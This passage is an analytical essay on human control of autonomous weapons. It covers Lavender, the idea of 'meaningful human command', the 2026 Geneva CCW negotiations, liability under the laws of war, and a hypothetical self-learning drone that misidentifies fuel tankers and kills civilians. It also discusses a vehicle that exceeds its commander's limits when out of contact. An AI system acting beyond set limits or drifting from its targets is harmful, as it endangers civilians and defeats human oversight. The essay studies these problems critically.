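Whether Lavender met the tracking condition depends on whose reasons it had to respond to. If its commanders wanted to attack as many militants as possible in a short time, and accepted one mistake in ten, then it responded well to their reasons. But it responded poorly to the reasons in the laws of war, which require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

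Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that their definition requires the system to track human reasons but does not specify whose. The reasons could be the operator's, the designer's or the legislature's. They also accept that people will disagree about which reasons are relevant, and that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals.

This is a reasonable answer for deciding whom to blame. The more closely Lavender matched its commanders' wishes, the more clearly they were responsible for the results. But the same answer makes meaningful human control a weak protection for anyone on the list. If an army may choose the relevant reasons, it can make a careless weapon pass the test by lowering its own standards. A rule meant to protect civilians has to specify the reasons itself, for instance by requiring a system to respond to evidence that a person is not a fighter.

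### Command instead of control

The opposite complaint is that human control is too demanding. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Adam Hepworth and colleagues argue that it is paradoxical to buy autonomous machines and then limit their autonomy so that people can control them. An enemy can jam the link between operator and machine, and the machine loses the speed that made it worth having if a person must follow every step. The paper takes the phrase "meaningful human command" from the 2023 proposal for advance control directives, but bases its version on mission command. Under this doctrine, which many Western armies say they follow, a commander states the purpose, the limits and the desired result, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it.

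Their example is an unarmed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes, and he chooses one that is partly hidden by trees. He tells it to notify him, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust slows it down, which adds 2 or 3 per cent, so it carries on. Then a fallen tree requires a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through, and it takes the detour anyway because delay might kill the patient. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already partway round.

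This is sensible for an ambulance. A weapon that followed the same sequence would exceed its limit at the very point where its commander had asked to hear from it, and he would be approving an attack he could no longer prevent, which would be another case of approval without control. A commander can avoid this by ordering the weapon to hold its fire whenever it cannot reach him, but he then gives up some of the autonomy that Hepworth and colleagues want to preserve.

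Mission command also relies on subordinates who understand what an order is for. The officer who told the Patriot batteries to bring their launchers to ready wanted them to prepare. A human gunner might have asked whether he also meant her to fire. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of this problem, saying that mutual trust does not apply to machines, that designers may be unable to predict everything these machines will do, and that commanders need realistic training to learn their limits.

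They answer the worry about blame by saying that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's use, and that accountability should lie with the whole military unit and its established rules. Such a chain led to the Tornado's loss, and afterwards a minister said that no single cause was to blame. A unit can answer for a death by explaining it, but to decide who deserves blame we still have to ask what particular people in the unit knew and could have changed.

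Hepworth and colleagues disagree with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven less than it seems, because they define control differently, as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions, tracking and tracing, do not require this. A commander who understood her machine, set limits that it reliably stayed within and accepted the blame for its mistakes could meet both conditions without watching it. She would have more control than an officer who has 20 seconds for each name on a list.

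## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons: writing human control into rules

An army that sets its own standard of human control may set it too low, so governments have been trying since 2014 to agree on a common one. They meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on "elements" of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. In November the parties gave themselves two more years to develop it and left open whether it will be legally binding.

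### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to check whether their new weapons are lawful. In 2013 the group argued that people should have such control over each attack, and later that year it told diplomats what this would involve. Those planning an attack would need to know about the target area, why the system had proposed a particular object as a target, and what effects the weapon would have. A person would have to start the attack by a deliberate act. The people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have to answer for the result.

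The American wording is slightly older. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained in Geneva in 2018 that no single level suits every situation, and that a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually.

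Suppose a commander sends a group of drones to destroy any rocket launchers they find in a ten-kilometre square over six hours. Under the directive, she has to judge beforehand whether the drones are suitable for that area and period, and use them with care and within the laws of war. If they have passed realistic tests and she has good information about the area, she may meet this standard without further contact with them.

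Article 36 would ask what she knew about each attack, so its answer depends on what counts as one attack. If every strike is a separate attack, she controls none of them, because she doesn't know what the drones will hit. If the whole patrol is a single attack, she may control it fairly well, and the two standards nearly coincide. Neither "meaningful" nor "appropriate" specifies how large an area or how long a patrol is acceptable.

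In 2019 the parties to the convention endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under one of them, people must remain responsible for decisions about using weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This rules out blaming the machine, an excuse that California has since barred in civil cases, but it doesn't identify who is responsible instead, or ensure that this person knew enough to be at fault.

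Campaigners think human control would fill this gap. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the international coalition Stop Killer Robots, argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That is too strong, because a commander who launches a weapon she knows she can't control is to blame for launching it. The better argument for control is that it might save civilians' lives, which blaming the commander afterwards cannot do.

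### Who answers under existing law

International law already imposes duties on states and on individuals. A state is responsible for its own conduct when that conduct breaches one of its obligations. Its conduct includes whatever its soldiers do as members of its armed forces, even if they exceed their orders. If a soldier launches a drone that chooses its own target, the attack still counts as the state's conduct. The state can be held responsible even if no individual is found guilty.

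An army can kill civilians without breaching the laws of war. Those laws forbid attacks on civilians, indiscriminate attacks, and attacks expected to do excessive harm to civilians. They also require armies to take every feasible precaution. If an army took those precautions and an unforeseeable fault still sent a missile into a bus, it might owe the passengers' families nothing. Even if the army did breach the law, the families may have nowhere to bring a claim, because states are usually immune from suits in one another's courts.

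An officer who orders a war crime is guilty of it. Command responsibility also makes her guilty of crimes by her subordinates that she culpably failed to prevent or punish, but treaties differ on what she must have known. Under the First Additional Protocol of 1977, she must have had information that should have enabled her to conclude that a crime was coming. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, it is enough that a military commander should have known. If a report warning that her troops mistreat prisoners lies unread on her desk, she might be convicted under either standard. If she never asked for reports, she is more likely to be convicted under the Court's standard than under the Protocol's. Both standards require that someone under her command commit a crime, which a drone cannot do.

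In their 2015 report *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued that a fully autonomous weapon could kill unlawfully and leave everyone involved free of liability. The machine would have no criminal intent, and its commander would often be unable to foresee or prevent what it did. Victims would find it hard to sue because American law protects the armed forces and their contractors from many claims, and proving a defect in a complicated weapon is expensive, especially for people in a distant war zone. Compensation without proof of fault would help victims but would not condemn anyone.

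The argument is strongest for war crimes, which usually require intent or knowledge. It is weaker for lesser offences such as neglect of duty, which many armies punish. An officer neglects her duty if she sends out a weapon that she knows nobody has tested. She is still to blame, but her punishment may be light compared with the number of deaths, so some of the legal gap remains.

### What the experts agreed in September

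The expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had been revising a draft since 2024. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version included a ban on weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". By the last week of talks, this had become "control and human judgment", and neither version used the word "meaningful". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

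The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It starts by defining the weapons it covers. The draft that Article 36 (2025) discussed defined them as systems that "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without a human user intervening in those tasks. Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch explained that the final definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it for, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. If the planners have picked out a particular enemy formation, that is a specific group of targets. But if they give the system only a category and it chooses which objects to attack, the definition applies. It would therefore cover the drones hunting for rocket launchers.

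The definition presumably covers Patriot too, even when the crew approves every shot, because Patriot can also fire by itself. It would not cover Lavender, which only proposed people to attack, while others did the bombing. A July 2024 draft came closer to covering such cases by extending the definition to weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation, a change Article 36 (2024) welcomed. A drone that gave its operator two seconds to approve each strike would probably have counted under that draft.

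**Control.** The draft that governments discussed that summer specified what control involves. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, lists its components:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether an attack is lawful and ethical
- limits on matters such as the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements
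- an assurance that only a human can change the system's targets and mission parameters
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

These would have given a commander much more guidance than "meaningful" or "appropriate" does. It is less clear how much of this survived. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, held the following week, In den Bosch said the agreed elements specify how people exercise control and judgment. Panama complained that the elements lack practical guidance on how to do so. Austria said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and that important paragraphs were gone.

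Governments also disagree about whether the requirement of control is new. One of In den Bosch's revisions moved the draft's passage on control from the part about existing law to the part about duties specific to these weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. But Türkiye stated for the record before the adoption that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Italy described the agreed control as direct or indirect, which suggests that a commander can exercise it by setting limits before launch, as the American directive allows.

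**Unpredictability.** The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes and helps to develop the laws of war. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) highlights another rule in the July draft, a ban on using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. The draft also required tests in realistic and varied conditions.

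On 3 September In den Bosch weakened a related paragraph that had required states to ensure that people understood something about the weapon. He thought understanding was difficult to ensure, so the new version required only that it "can be understood" (United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026)). After the adoption, he summarized the requirement as applying to a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

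The new version protects civilians less, because it allows an officer to launch a weapon she doesn't understand, as long as she could have understood it. It is still useful for deciding whom to blame, because if she never tried to understand the weapon, her ignorance is her fault. The tracing condition for meaningful human control similarly requires someone in a position to understand.

The part of the summer draft most relevant to adaptive machines was the rule that only a human can change a weapon's targets and mission parameters. After the adoption, France said that two of the missing elements were legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system changing its own mission parameters. The United States also said the group had run out of time to agree on when and how states should review modifications.

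Even if governments restore the rule, they will have to define what counts as a parameter. The drones' order to attack rocket launchers could stay the same while they learned to identify fuel tankers as rocket launchers. In Wiener's terms, the order would be a constraint, but what counts as a rocket launcher would be a preference. A safer rule would prevent the weapon from changing how it recognises targets during a mission, but let it learn better routes or ways round jamming.

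An earlier draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), contained a paragraph saying that states "shall" refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that could not comply with the laws of war. On 3 September, In den Bosch removed it. Some delegations had objected that "shall" sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. The paragraph mattered for responsibility because it covered the people who make and buy weapons, whose decisions come long before any commander receives them.

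The March draft kept the principle that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and In den Bosch said the final elements include measures on responsibility and accountability. But France also listed how to put accountability into practice as unfinished.

### A weapon that learns after launch

Suppose the commander's drones keep learning in the air. A burning rocket launcher usually explodes again when its ammunition catches fire, so the program treats a second explosion as a sign that the target was correct. Early in the patrol, one drone misidentifies a parked fuel tanker as a launcher. The tanker explodes twice, and the program adjusts to look for similar vehicles. An hour later the drones destroy three tankers at a village filling station and kill 12 people.

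The manufacturer had tested the program 300 times without a mistake. If it had really made a mistake once in 100 attempts, the chance of a perfect result would have been

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

so the tests were good evidence that the error rate was below 1 per cent in similar conditions. But they were evidence about the program as it was before take-off. They were a poor guide to how it would behave after it had learned from the first tanker.

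Under existing law, the state would be responsible for the launch. It probably breached its duty to take precautions, since its engineers could have tested the learning on simulated fuel tankers or switched it off. If so, it would owe compensation. The commander is much less likely to be convicted of a war crime. She did not mean to attack civilians, and the International Criminal Court generally requires intent or knowledge, so recklessness would usually not be enough. Command responsibility would not help the prosecutor either.

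Her position would be much worse if she had watched the first tanker burn, recognised the mistake and let the patrol continue. The laws of war require an attacker to call off an attack when it becomes clear that the target is not military. In that case she could have saved the village by recalling the drones, and her trust in the tests would no longer be a defence.

The American directive might have caught the problem earlier. It requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, a review by senior officials before development and another before use in the field. It also requires new tests after changes to the system, to check that its safety features still work. A program that changes after every explosion can't go back to the test range between strikes, so the developers would have had to turn off the learning or test beforehand what the program might learn. But a deputy secretary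 can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, as it often is in wartime. The directive is also the department's internal policy, so the villagers could not claim compensation under it.

The summer draft would have given the villagers several protections, and the most useful might have been the limit on the number of engagements. If the drones were required to stop after each strike until somebody examined the result, they could not have learned from one mistake to make three more. The rule about targets and parameters would have been easier to evade, because the commander could have insisted that the target was still "rocket launchers".

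The ICRC wanted to add a rule restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Other objects are military only while somebody uses them that way. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon, and the weapon may not detect the change. The commander's order would have complied with this rule, since rocket launchers are military by nature, but what the drones learned would not have. The ICRC also wanted to ban weapons that target people. That ban would not have applied here, because the drones were searching for vehicles, although there were people beside the vehicles.

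The adopted elements are not binding, so neither the state nor the commander could break them. They could still affect the argument about what each should have known. If a government has agreed that people must be able to understand a weapon's effects in different circumstances, it can hardly claim that it had no reason to ask what the drones might learn. Whoever approved the learning without testing it deserves much of the blame for the 12 deaths. The commander shares that blame if she knew that the drones would keep learning and did not ask about it.

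### The Review Conference

In September 2025, a group of 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to do so, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Before the Review Conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year.

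Russia, the United States and others opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law was enough, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. Russia had also told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of control. India wanted more time to deliberate. It argued that technology was changing quickly, that states face different security problems, and that rules should not get in the way of legitimate research.

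The claim that existing law is enough is only partly right. Existing law applies to the fuel-tanker strike and would probably condemn it, but it leaves each army to decide whether learning in flight is compatible with its duty to take feasible precautions. An army may decide wrongly before anyone outside can challenge it. A specific rule would settle the question before launch. India's concern about changing technology is a reason to draft the rule narrowly, since a ban on all learning might stop a drone from adapting to bad weather. If some autonomous weapons would spare civilians, as Russia argues, that is a reason to permit them, but their makers would still need to demonstrate this in tests.

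The ICRC had argued that existing law needs strengthening, which went further than the seven states' supporters needed to go. It had difficulty imagining realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It mentioned civilians as well as wounded and surrendering soldiers, like those the bomber kills in Sparrow's example. It also feared that police forces would use such weapons and that criminals or armed groups would get hold of them. Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warned of biased algorithms and weaker accountability for unlawful killings, and asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty.

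The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without that mandate. An Associated Press report carried by WFTV describes the outcome as a softened agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The experts will meet again in 2027 and 2028 and recommend a legal form for the instrument, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and complained that the parties had shut them out of many discussions.

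Because the talks require consensus, opponents will have another chance to block a treaty in 2028, so supporters may look elsewhere. In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to Anews, and the Assembly can start negotiations without everyone's agreement. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and some of the armies most likely to use these weapons might stay out, as Russia, China and the United States did from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. But because that treaty bans the mines outright, officers in its member states don't have to decide whether using them would leave an appropriate level of human judgment.
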